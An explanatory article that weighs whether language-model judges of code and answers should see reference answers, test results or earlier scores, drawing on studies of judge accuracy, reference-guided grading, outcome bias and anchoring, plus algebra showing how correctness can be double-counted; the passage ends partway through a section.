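# Should a language-model judge see reference answers and test results when programs already check correctness?

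## What tests and model judges each measure, and what a judge can be shown

Developers of AI systems need to grade far more responses than people have time to read, so they leave most of the grading to software. A programmatic check is code that decides whether a response meets a requirement, for example by running tests or comparing a final answer with a stored one. A judge is a language model that scores a response or gives a verdict on it. Many systems use both on the same response. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the usual arrangement for coding tasks. In this arrangement, unit tests establish correctness by running the code on known inputs and checking the results, and a language model uses a written rubric to assess the code's overall quality.

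A program may already have tested whether the response works before the judge reads it. The system's designers can show the judge the test result, perhaps with a reference answer, or withhold it. Knowing whether the response is correct may make some of the judge's scores more accurate and may distort others.

### A running example

A user asks a model for a Python function, parse_date, that converts written dates such as "5 March 2024" or "05/03/2024" to the standard form 2024-03-05, along with a short explanation of how it works. The function must assume that the day comes before the month and raise an error for dates that do not exist. The model returns thirty lines of code and two paragraphs of prose. A program runs twenty tests on the function, and a judge scores the code's readability and the explanation, each from 1 to 5.

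Suppose the function treats every fourth year as a leap year. It then accepts 29 February 1900, which never existed because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Nineteen tests pass and one fails. The explanation is clear but includes the false statement that the function rejects every impossible date.

### Why systems use both graders

Code can directly check facts that a model judge has to infer. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of grader on 120 computer-use tasks, in which an AI agent operates desktop programs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Human annotators decided whether the agent had succeeded on each task, and both graders scored the same runs against the same checklists. Coded verifiers queried the application, reading saved files, databases and settings. A language-model judge read the agent's record of its actions,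 picked the steps most likely to hold evidence, and examined the screenshots from those steps, requesting more if needed. The verifiers matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. The gap was narrower on individual checklist items, with 97.3% agreement against 92.2%, but one misjudged item can change the verdict on a whole task. Many of the agent mistakes that determined the outcome were hard to see on screen. For example, an agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, and the screenshot would look almost right.

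The comparison favours code for checking application state, but it does not separate the effect of using code from the effect of having different evidence. The verifiers read the application's state while the judge saw pictures of it, and Wei and colleagues did not test a judge that had the state as well. A language model's judgments also helped to debug the verifiers. An earlier version agreed with the annotators only 85.2% of the time, so the team ran 450 practice tasks and compared the verifiers' results with a language model's verdicts. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The checking code was at fault in 76 of those, and the repair procedure fixed 68.

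Wei and colleagues also excluded 17 tasks from the benchmark's results because each had at least one criterion that code could not fully check. In the drawing program Draw.io, for example, a verifier can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may be unable to tell whether the arrow joins the boxes as intended.

Outside desktop software, there is much more that programs cannot check. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) combined two model-based scores with automatically written code checks for explicit constraints such as length, format and required words. They measured how well the combination ranked better responses above worse ones. Adding the code checks raised the result for precise instruction-following from 68.3 to 71.0, but left mathematics at 88.1 and barely changed factuality, which went from 79.7 to 79.5.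 These checks were simpler than a good test suite, and Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the checks cannot establish factual accuracy or the validity of reasoning. The tests for parse_date likewise cannot establish either for the explanation, because they don't take it as input.

Code can pass its tests and still be poorly written. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a coding benchmark that uses tests to check behaviour and a language model to judge qualities such as readability and idiom. In one task, the agent had to route all warnings through a new logging function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through that function but wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But the code now depends on the logging function writing to the error stream, and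 changing where the function writes would split the message in two.

Tests can also be wrong about correctness. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that roughly half of the test-passing patches would not have been merged. The estimate adjusts for the maintainers' strictness, because they accepted only 68% of the human-written patches that had already been merged. They rejected some AI-written patches for style, but found that others did not fix the issue or broke other code. Conversely, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that tests written to validate one particular change can be too strict and fail other valid solutions.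 A verdict, meaning a check's pass or fail result or a statement of that result, is therefore good evidence of correctness but sometimes mistaken.

Programs can measure more than correctness, so not everything else has to be left to the judge. Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Functional Correctness*, ran static analysis tools, which inspect code without executing it, on 65,663 Python programs from 73 models. They found differences in maintainability that correctness did not capture. But these tools also miss some problems. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, reviewed 628 studies of ways to improve AI-written code and re-ran ten techniques. One technique, which gave an analyser's warnings back to the model to fix, reduced the number of warnings, but a judge rated the resulting code lower for every model.

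It is unclear how far to trust the judge in such a case, because judges vary greatly in how well their scores match human opinion. For *CoReEval*, the benchmark introduced in *From Metrics to Models* (2026), ten language models produced 1.4 million readability evaluations of 656 code snippets. Their scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. On those figures, the readability mark for parse_date would be close to noise. The correlation with averaged human scores was much higher, at 0.81 over 450 completions, in *DevBench* (2026), a code-completion benchmark whose judge scored relevance to the surrounding code and helpfulness for the task. Relevance and helpfulness are probably more closely related than readability to whether the code does its job, which may explain part of the difference.

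### What a judge might see

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the ordinary judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the thing under evaluation, C is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the resulting score or verdict. Such a judge cannot look up anything outside x and C. For parse_date, x is the code with its explanation, and the designer decides what to include in C.

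Source material is whatever the response had to respect: an instruction, retrieved passages, or the article that a summary condenses. In the example, it is the user's request. Without that request, a judge might mark the function down for reading 05/03/2024 as 5 March, even though the user asked for that. A blind judge sees the task, its source material and the response, but nothing that states or reveals the right result. (*DevBench* uses "blind" to mean that the judge does not know which model wrote the code.) An informed judge also sees at least one of the items below.

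A reference answer is one already accepted as correct or good that the judge can compare with the response. Here it could be an experienced programmer's version of parse_date that includes the rule about century years. The judge could compare the response with this version and notice that the response lacks the rule. But if the reference used Python's standard date library and the response did its own arithmetic, the judge could mistake that harmless difference for a fault. Many developers already have a reference, since Anthropic recommends writing one for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the graders work.

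Raw test output is more specific. It might report that nineteen tests passed, and that parse_date returned 1900-02-29 for "29/02/1900" where the test expected an error. This locates the bug and shows that a sentence in the explanation is false. You et al. observe that the text a judge reads may lack execution results of this kind. Because the output includes the input and the expected result, the judge can compare the test with the user's request and discount it if it checked for something the user never asked for.

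A judge given only the verdict "failed" learns that something is wrong but not where, so it cannot tell whether the explanation shares the fault, and it cannot spot a bad test. The maintainers in METR's study were also given a bare verdict. They could not run the projects' tests on the old versions of the code, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. They still rejected many patches, some for failing to solve the problem. No comparison group reviewed the same patches without the verdict, so the study cannot show whether knowing it made the maintainers more lenient.

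Finally, a judge can be shown an earlier score, such as a previous judge's 2 out of 5 for readability. The score may be informative if that grader was careful, but it can also cause anchoring, in which a value or verdict seen beforehand influences a later judgment. People are open to this kind of influence. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed human raters GPT-4's judgments where the two had disagreed. The raters called GPT-4's view reasonable in 75% of those cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some may have recognised a better argument and others may have deferred to GPT-4, but the figures don't distinguish between the two.

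### Two aims of judging

Whether the judge should see any of this depends on what it is meant to decide. If it is meant to decide whether a response is correct, test output and a sound reference answer are directly relevant, and the natural measure of success is how often the judge is right. It can err by accepting a wrong response or by rejecting an acceptable one. Over-rejection is the share of acceptable responses that it rejects.

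The other aim is to judge qualities that correctness does not settle, and the judge's score on such a criterion is a quality score. Repairing the leap-year rule in parse_date changes a single line, and a programmer would find the repaired function about as easy to read as the faulty one, so the readability score should barely change. If the judge gives 4 to the repaired version and 2 to the faulty one, correctness has probably affected a score meant to measure something else. Psychologists use the term halo effect for the general tendency of an impression on one criterion to affect the scores on others. Spillover is one case of this, the change in a quality score that comes from the judge knowing or inferring that the response is correct. Blind judging may not prevent it, since a capable judge may find the bug by reading the code. Spillover can lead to double-counting, in which correctness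 gets more weight than intended because it enters through both the program's score and the judge's. The weight of correctness also depends on how a system combines the two scores, for instance with a gate, a rule that counts the quality score only if the programmatic check passes.

The explanation's score combines clarity and accuracy. The explanation says that the function rejects every impossible date, but the failed test for the year 1900 shows that this is false. A judge that knows about the failed test can catch the error, but it may also rate the writing as less clear even though it is easy to follow.

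### The origin of reference-guided grading

The practice of giving judges a reference answer grew out of work on whether language models could stand in for human raters of chatbots. To test this, Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to mathematics. They described three ways to use a judge: comparing two answers, scoring a single answer, and grading with a reference solution in view, which they called reference-guided grading. GPT-4, their strongest judge, agreed with human experts in 85% of cases where both had named a winner. It was much less dependable on mathematics, where the answers under review misled it even on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately.

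Zheng and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a chain-of-thought prompt, which told GPT-4 to solve the problem itself before grading. The prompt also contained the candidates' answers, and GPT-4 often repeated their exact mistakes. In the second, GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate step, without the candidates' answers, and the system then added that solution to the judging prompt as the reference. The test used ten mathematics questions with answers from two weaker models, LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order swapped, for twenty judgments per method.

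| Method | Judgments in which GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | 14 of 20 |
| Solve first, then grade (chain-of-thought) | 6 of 20 |
| Reference answer in the prompt | 3 of 20 |

The drop from fourteen failures to three is large even for so small a test, but the difference between six and three is too small to rank the two remedies. The reference contained nothing GPT-4 could not work out for itself. The gain came from fixing an answer before the candidates' reasoning could influence it. However, the references were unfiltered model output that nobody had checked for correctness, a weakness that *No Free Labels* (2025) later examined. The test also counted only wrong answers that the judge accepted, so it doesn't show how often a judge with a reference rejects correct ones.

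## The case for giving the judge a reference answer

A judge without a reference answer must work out what a correct response would contain, then decide whether the given response qualifies. A mistake in the first step carries over to the second. If a judge wrongly treats every fourth year as a leap year, it will accept the faulty parse_date because the code follows the same rule. With a correct version to compare against, it only has to spot the missing century rule. Comparing is usually easier than solving, so a judge that could not have written the correct function may still be able to use it to find the fault in another.

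Averages can hide how badly a judge does on questions it cannot solve. Suppose a judge can solve 90% of the questions in a benchmark, grades the responses to those correctly 95% of the time, and guesses on the rest. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%, which looks dependable. But strong models differ mainly on the hardest questions, where the judge is guessing. The problem grows when the model being evaluated is more capable than the judge.

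An early study, *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), found that models could accurately judge other answers to questions they had answered wrongly when given the reference answer.

### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

*No Free Labels*, by researchers at Kensho Technologies and MIT, provides the most direct test. The researchers first checked the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asked for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but GPT-4 made a sign error and concluded that the points lay on a straight line, with an area of 0.

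The team corrected these references by hand and added BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with answers written by experts. Each question took about an hour to create. One question is how a two-year lease on telephones affects a company's accounts after nine months. Answering it requires an accounting rule and several steps of arithmetic.

Six models answered all 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three people graded each response, and finance analysts did most of the grading. The team dropped the 13% of responses that had no clear majority verdict. Five of the six models then acted as judges under three conditions: with no reference answer, with an answer the judge had written itself, and with a human-written answer. They graded single responses as correct or incorrect, and in a separate test picked the correct response from a pair.

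The team measured agreement between judges and people with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = 1 − (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the judge and the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share expected by chance. If each calls half of the responses correct, they would agree on 50% by chance, so actual agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

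Human-written references improved every judge. When grading single responses, GPT-4o's score rose from 0.47 without a reference to 0.68 with one, and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 0.24 to 0.63. The table splits these results by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own | Human | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own | Human |
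|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered wrongly. Giving them their own answers as references rarely helped much, since those answers were wrong. This limits Zheng and colleagues' remedy, because a reference the judge writes itself cannot supply knowledge the judge lacks.

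Some of the gap between the two halves of the table could be an artefact, because kappa depends on the mix of right and wrong responses, which may differ between them. The test with pairs avoids this problem because every pair contained one correct and one incorrect response. In that test, GPT-4o scored 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the others. With a human-written reference, it scored 0.92 and 0.83.

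The quality of the reference could matter more than the strength of the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B with human-written references reached 0.63 on single responses, while GPT-4o with its own references reached 0.52. Much of the advantage disappeared when the team compared human-written references with GPT-4o answers that people had confirmed to be correct, so human authorship was not the main reason for it. A slightly wrong reference could be worse than none, and *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that scores also become unreliable when a reference contradicts the answer the judge would give.

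Good references also reduced favouritism. Judges accepted wrong responses more often when they had written those responses themselves, and human-written references narrowed the difference.

The design probably inflates the benefit, because the human graders also saw the reference and were told to grade as if it were correct even if they found an error in it. The judges given the reference were likewise told that it was always correct. Using the same reference would bring the two groups' verdicts closer together even where it was wrong or too narrow. Experts had checked each BFF-Bench answer at least twice, so errors should be rare. Shared mistakes are more likely when a sound response took a different approach from the reference.

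### Stronger judges and generous grading

The judges in that experiment are now old. A stronger model can solve more of the questions it grades, but it still cannot know everything. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and two small open-weight models as judges, using 755 questions about perovskite solar cells. Many of the questions ask for a statistic drawn from a large body of research, such as the median efficiency of a certain kind of cell. A program computed the right answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices, so they did not depend on human graders. Six question-answering systems produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct.

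| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, no reference | Correct answers rejected, no reference | Wrong answers accepted, with reference | Correct answers rejected, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11.1% | 30.7% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.7% | 41.1% | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.0% | 22.4% | 17.0% | 7.3% |

Without the reference, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the computed truth on 84.9% of answers, but a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on 79.6%. The reference raised Claude Opus 5.5's kappa from 0.557 to 0.982. Even Qwen3-8B with the reference had a higher kappa (0.621) than Claude Opus 5.5 without it, although their raw agreement was almost identical.

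Han and colleagues also tested the judges with the material each system had retrieved but no reference. This barely helped Claude Opus 5.5, raising kappa to 0.576, because a few passages cannot confirm a median taken over hundreds of papers. It helped more with the one system that queried a database, since the judge could inspect the queries and their results. The share of that system's wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from 46.6% to 26.0% with the retrieved material, compared with 0.8% when the judge had the reference.

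Errors of this size can reverse the conclusion of an evaluation. Without the reference answer, both small judges gave first place to a system that had no access to the literature. That system was right 4.2% of the time, the lowest rate of the six systems.

The small judges were far too generous. Qwen3-8B passed 62.1% of all answers, three times the share that were correct. Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found the same tendency across three languages in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*. They first measured each judge's knowledge of the task it was grading, then varied whether the prompt included a reference answer and where it appeared. Without a reference answer, the judges tended to give wrong answers credit. In some settings, adding one reversed as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect decisions.

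That figure is the top of the range, and a reversal is an improvement only if the new verdict is right. A judge that accepted any reference uncritically would also reverse many of its verdicts. Kranti and Vajjala therefore compared the changes with a subset of human labels and found that the changes generally went in the same direction as the human judgments. They recommend checking a judge against references on a sample of the task before relying on it without them.

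Not every blind judge is generous, however. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected nearly a third of the correct solar-cell answers and accepted only about a ninth of the wrong ones. Because wrong answers were much more common, the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out, and its verdicts gave an overall accuracy of 23.0%, close to the true 20.4%. A developer who looked only at the total would have thought the judge reliable.

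### Training with a judge that sees a reference

Developers also use judges to train models, and those models can learn the judge's mistakes. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, examined whether references help with open-ended instructions, for which no program can decide which response is best.

They first worked on the judge. Their prompt, RefEval, gives it an instruction, two responses and a reference answer, and has it choose the response that follows the instruction better. The prompt describes the reference as effective and factually correct, with instructions to check facts and numbers against it, consider how closely each response matches it, and discourage material that goes beyond it.

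Telling the judge how to use the reference made a difference. RefEval, which gives such directions, agreed with human preferences 79.1% of the time, averaged over eleven open-weight judges and five datasets, against 73.7% for the same team's reference-free prompt. Two older prompts that included a reference but gave little guidance on how to use it were only about two percentage points more accurate than their reference-free versions. GPT-4o wrote most of the references.

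Weaker judges generally gained more from references. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 71.8% to 79.4%, whereas Llama 3.1 70B went from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen 2.5 14B fell from 83.3% to 82.4%. GPT-4o gained less than one point from references it wrote itself, but human-edited references raised its accuracy from 85.4% to 88.4% on one deliberately difficult dataset. This fits the results of *No Free Labels*, since a reference seems to help most when it contains something the judge could not have produced.

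For the training experiment, Shi and colleagues used two small models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B. The stronger DeepSeek-V3 wrote references for 60,000 instructions, and the small models first learned to imitate them. Each model then wrote five responses to every instruction and acted as its own judge, comparing all ten possible pairs with the reference in view. The responses with the best and worst average results became a training pair for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that minimises this loss:

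L = −E[ log σ( β log( p(y₊|x) / p₀(y₊|x) ) − β log( p(y₋|x) / p₀(y₋|x) ) ) ]

In this formula, x is the instruction, y₊ the better response and y₋ the worse one. The model in training assigns each response a probability p, which was p₀ before this stage began. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, β controls how close the model stays to its starting point, and E averages over the training pairs. The loss falls when the better response gains probability relative to the worse one. The reference answer does not appear in the formula, so at this stage it influences the model only by changing which responses the judge selects.

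Two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, then compared the trained models' responses with GPT-4's, using another language model as the judge.

| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the references only | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Imitation, then DPO with a reference-free judge | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
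| Imitation, then DPO with a reference-guided judge | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |

Most of the improvement over imitation came from judging without a reference, which added 11.6 to 16.3 points. Showing the judge the reference added another 2.3 to 5.6 points. The smallest of these gains, for Qwen on Arena-Hard, is within the margins of error. The gains also varied with the source of the references. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them, the gains for Llama were 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard.

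Training with the reference-guided judge produced models about as good as those trained with ArmoRM, a specialised scoring model. Building such a scoring model normally takes a large supply of human or AI preference labels, whereas the references from DeepSeek-V3 cost about $40. Both self-judging models were small, though, and small models gained the most from references in the accuracy tests, so a frontier model judging its own work might benefit less.

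Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, made a similar comparison with a separate judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions by reinforcement learning, using GPT-4o-mini's scores as the reward. They then tested the trained models on 1,000 health conversations from HealthBench, which grades responses against criteria written by physicians. A model trained on the judge's overall marks out of ten scored 23.9%. One trained on marks the judge gave after comparing each response with a reference answer scored 31.7%.

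The reference may not account for the whole difference. The second prompt also listed accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness as criteria, while the first mentioned only overall quality.

In other runs, Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for each question, and the judge saw the rubric instead of the reference. For example, one reference recommends giving a patient about 150 milliequivalents of sodium bicarbonate in the first four hours of treatment, and the rubric written from it requires a response to recommend that dose. Training with rubrics based on references led to a score of 35.9%, compared with 32.0% for rubrics written without them. A judge can therefore benefit from the contents of a reference without reading it. A better rubric writer could also make up part of the difference, since rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without references led to a score of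 34.2%.

### What if a program already checks correctness?

A designer who already runs tests can object that these experiments don't show whether a reference helps once correctness is known. *No Free Labels* and Han and colleagues measured how well judges recognise correct responses. In the solar-cell experiment, a program had already determined which answers were correct, and Claude Opus 5.5 with the reference matched its verdict 99.4% of the time. That is an excellent result for a judge of correctness, but it adds little if the designer already has the program's verdict. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) likewise found that, for tasks with a single right answer, the most precise check it measured was a program that compared the output with that answer.

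The training experiments and the tests of human preference cover more than correctness, but they combine it with everything else. Suppose that correctness decides a share p of the comparisons between two responses, and that style decides the rest. If a reference changes the judge's accuracy on the first group by Δc and on the second by Δs, the overall change is

ΔA = p·Δc + (1 − p)·Δs

RefEval's overall gain was 5.4 points. If p is one half, the judge could have reached that figure by improving 5.4 points on both correctness and style, 10.8 points on correctness and none on style, or 14.8 points on correctness while getting 4 points worse on style.

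The results by type of task give some support to the second reading. When Shi and colleagues sorted the benchmark questions into four categories, the models trained with a reference-guided judge improved substantially in coding and mathematics. On creative tasks, Qwen benefited less, though Llama still improved considerably. RefEval's instructions also suit a readability score poorly, because they reward closeness to the reference and readable code can take many forms.

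One of two good replies to the objection is that a program often checks only part of what makes a response correct. The annotators for *No Free Labels* marked a response wrong if any step was wrong, even when the final answer matched. A program that compares only final answers would have passed such a response. The human-written references set out the full working, so a judge could check each step against them. Similarly, a reference explanation for parse_date that mentions the century rule could help a judge notice the false claim in the response's explanation. However, the study's figures combine faulty steps with wrong final answers, so they do not show how much the references helped judges check the reasoning alone.

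The other reply is that an example of excellent work could show the judge what a 5 for readability requires. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that twelve judges' ratings of responses to 5,000 prompts crowded near the top of the scale when the judges had no reference, because most responses seem strong when read alone. Shi and colleagues found that references helped judges who marked responses one at a time from 1 to 5. With references, the eleven open-weight judges gave the higher mark to the response people preferred in 73.6% of cases, up from 67.8%, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did so in 81.7%, up from 80.0%. But those preferences again reflected both correctness and style.

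None of these experiments held correctness fixed, as a direct test would by using only correct responses. For parse_date, researchers could collect many versions that pass every test, ask programmers to rate their readability without seeing a reference, and have a judge score the same versions with and without the reference. If the reference helps the judge assess readability, the scores it gives with the reference should be closer to the programmers' ratings.

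## The case for keeping the judge blind

A language-model judge is worth adding only if its score contains information that the test results don't. Suppose correctness is meant to count for 60% of a response's total and readability for 40%. If the judge knows which responses passed their tests and marks only those as readable, its score repeats the test results, and correctness decides the whole total. Few judges would be that bad, but one that relies even partly on the test results still gives correctness more than its intended 60%.

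The judge also doesn't need the test result for some criteria. Everything that makes parse_date easy or hard to read is in the code itself, so the judge can assess readability without knowing whether the code passed.

When the judge and the program both assess correctness, keeping them independent also lets each expose the other's mistakes. Suppose the program misgrades 5% of responses, and a judge working alone grades 90% of those correctly. Disagreements between the two would then reveal program errors on 4.5% of all responses. If the judge saw the program's verdict and simply accepted it half the time, that figure would fall to 2.25%. Wei and colleagues found 76 faults in their checking code by examining its disagreements with a language model, and they would have missed some of them if the model had deferred to the code.

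### Outcome bias in people

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people called outcome bias, the tendency to rate a decision by how it turned out, even when the outcome is no evidence of how good the decision was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions and had them rate the thinking behind each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

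In one case, a man of 55 had chest pain that kept him from working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated that decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The ratings should have been the same, because the physician could not have known which would happen and the students had all the relevant facts the physician had.

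Over seven pairs of cases that differed only in their outcome, the average gap in ratings was 0.70. The true effect may have been larger, because every student saw both versions and many remembered their first rating and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, yet as a group those seven still rated the successes higher, as did each of the four who believed they had ignored the outcome.

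Two much larger studies have since repeated the heart-surgery case, showing each person only one version. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports an average rating of 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure when the physician made the decision. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) included the case in a survey of 2,058 Americans, who gave averages of 1.66 and 0.88. When the same people answered again about a month later, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04. In this survey, the physician whose patient died received the lower rating even though that operation had a stated death rate of 2%, against 8% for the one that succeeded.

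Results from people suggest that showing the judge the verdict and telling it to disregard the verdict when scoring readability may not work. In the study by Aiyer and colleagues, 44 participants said that outcomes should not count, yet they gave an average of 1.71 after success and 0.96 after failure. That group is small, so the size of its bias is uncertain. Most of the other participants thought outcomes should count, so much of the overall gap came from people applying a standard they endorsed.

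One possible cause is that people notice the arguments that fit the outcome. They think of the 8% risk if the patient dies on the operating table and of the five extra years if the patient recovers. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking another group to rate how important each argument was. People gave more weight to the arguments for the physicians' decisions after a success, but this pattern did not appear in the other cases, so it can be only part of the explanation. A judge of code could make a similar error. It might call the nested conditions in parse_date convoluted after reading "failed" but compact after reading "passed".

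The comparison with surgery is limited because the patient's death was bad luck, whereas a failed test usually points to a real fault in the code. Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome is fair evidence when the person judging lacks information the decision-maker had. By that standard, the failed test for the year 1900 is fair evidence about whether the explanation of parse_date is accurate, but poor evidence about readability, which the judge can assess directly.

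Language models also may not share the bias. Toubia and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini answer the survey as each participant, guided by that person's other answers. These simulated participants approved of the operation whatever its result, with no significant difference between the two versions. The study used one small, now dated model to simulate survey respondents, and the model was unusually favourable to medicine on another question as well. Still, the result shows that a designer cannot assume judges behave as people do.

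### Scores shown beside code

Research on programmers comes closer to a code judge's task. For *The Mind Is a Powerful Place*, Wyrich, Preikschat and colleagues (2020) had students read the same three Java methods and rate how hard each was to understand, from 0 to 10. Beside each method, the screen showed an invented understandability score, which was always 4 for one group and 8 for the other. The first group's ratings added up to 15.40 out of 30 and the second group's to 20.83, a difference of almost two points per method. Both groups did equally well, in speed and accuracy combined, on questions about what the code did, so the displayed score changed their ratings without measurably changing their understanding.

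*Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022) is a follow-up with 256 people, 50 of them professionals. It made the score less prominent by mentioning it only in the introduction, before participants saw the code, and it gave a control group no score. The score still influenced the ratings, and the study found no difference between students and professionals. The real difficulty of the code had a considerably larger standardised effect, 0.42 against 0.17 for the score.

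Both experiments are evidence of anchoring on a single criterion, because the displayed score and the participants' ratings concerned the same quality. Neither tested whether a program's correctness influences ratings of its readability, and participants in the follow-up were told that the code had no bugs.

Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, found that people judged software partly by the results that followed its advice. Their 75 participants tried to recognise pictures with advice from an automated aid, and reported their trust in it after every attempt. When the aid gave wrong advice, trust fell further if the participant's final answer was also wrong, even though the aid had made the same kind of mistake either way.

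### How correctness gets counted twice

A little algebra shows how spillover changes a ranking. Let C be the program's score for a response, from 0 if every test fails to 1 if every test passes. Let q be the response's true quality on the judge's criterion, also from 0 to 1. A perfect judge would report q. A judge influenced by correctness instead reports

S = q + k(C − 0.5)

where k is the amount of spillover. If k is 0, correctness has no effect. If k is 0.5, a response that passes every test scores half the scale higher than an equally readable one that fails them all. On a scale from 1 to 5, that is two points. A judge that gives the repaired parse_date a 4 for readability and the faulty one a 2 therefore has a k of 0.5, if the program counts any failed test as a complete failure. Subtracting 0.5 from C means that a half-correct response neither gains nor loses.

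The system adds the two scores with weights a and b:

T = aC + bS

Replacing S with the expression above gives

T = (a + bk)C + bq − bk/2

The last term is the same for every response, so it cannot affect the ranking. The weight on quality is still b, but the weight on correctness has grown from a to a + bk. With a = 0.6, b = 0.4 and k = 0.5, it rises from 0.6 to 0.8.

Suppose response A passes half its tests and is very well written, while response B passes more tests but is hard to read.

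| Response | C | q | Judge's score, k = 0 | Total, k = 0 | Judge's score, k = 0.5 | Total, k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

A wins narrowly under the weights the designer chose. With spillover, the judge raises B's quality score from 0.40 to 0.55 because B passed more tests, and B wins even though neither response has changed.

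The ranking reverses whenever A's advantage in quality is large enough to win under the intended weights but too small to win under the real ones. Writing ΔC for B's lead in correctness and Δq for A's lead in quality, the condition is

aΔC < bΔq < (a + bk)ΔC

Here the three values are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.24. B overtakes A when k exceeds one sixth. On a five-point scale, that is a difference of two thirds of a point between passing every test and failing every test. Modest spillover can therefore decide a close contest, although it would not overturn a wide lead. The formula is a simplification because it ignores the top and bottom of a real scale, where a response that already deserves full marks for readability cannot gain more from passing its tests.

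If correctness deserves extra weight, the designer can raise a, and everyone can see the choice. Spillover raises the weight without anyone deciding to, and by an amount nobody knows until they measure it.

In principle the designer could also correct for spillover. Lowering a to 0.4 in the example would bring the real weight on correctness back to 0.6. But this requires a good estimate of k, which withholding the verdict does not. k may differ between judges and between criteria, and the estimate would need updating with every new judge model. The arithmetic also changes if the designer combines the scores with a gate or compares only responses with the same test result.

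### What a blind judge can still infer

A judge that isn't shown the verdict may still find the bug by reading the code. The total spillover is therefore k = k₁ + k₂, where k₁ comes from the stated verdict and k₂ from what the judge works out for itself, and blinding removes only k₁.

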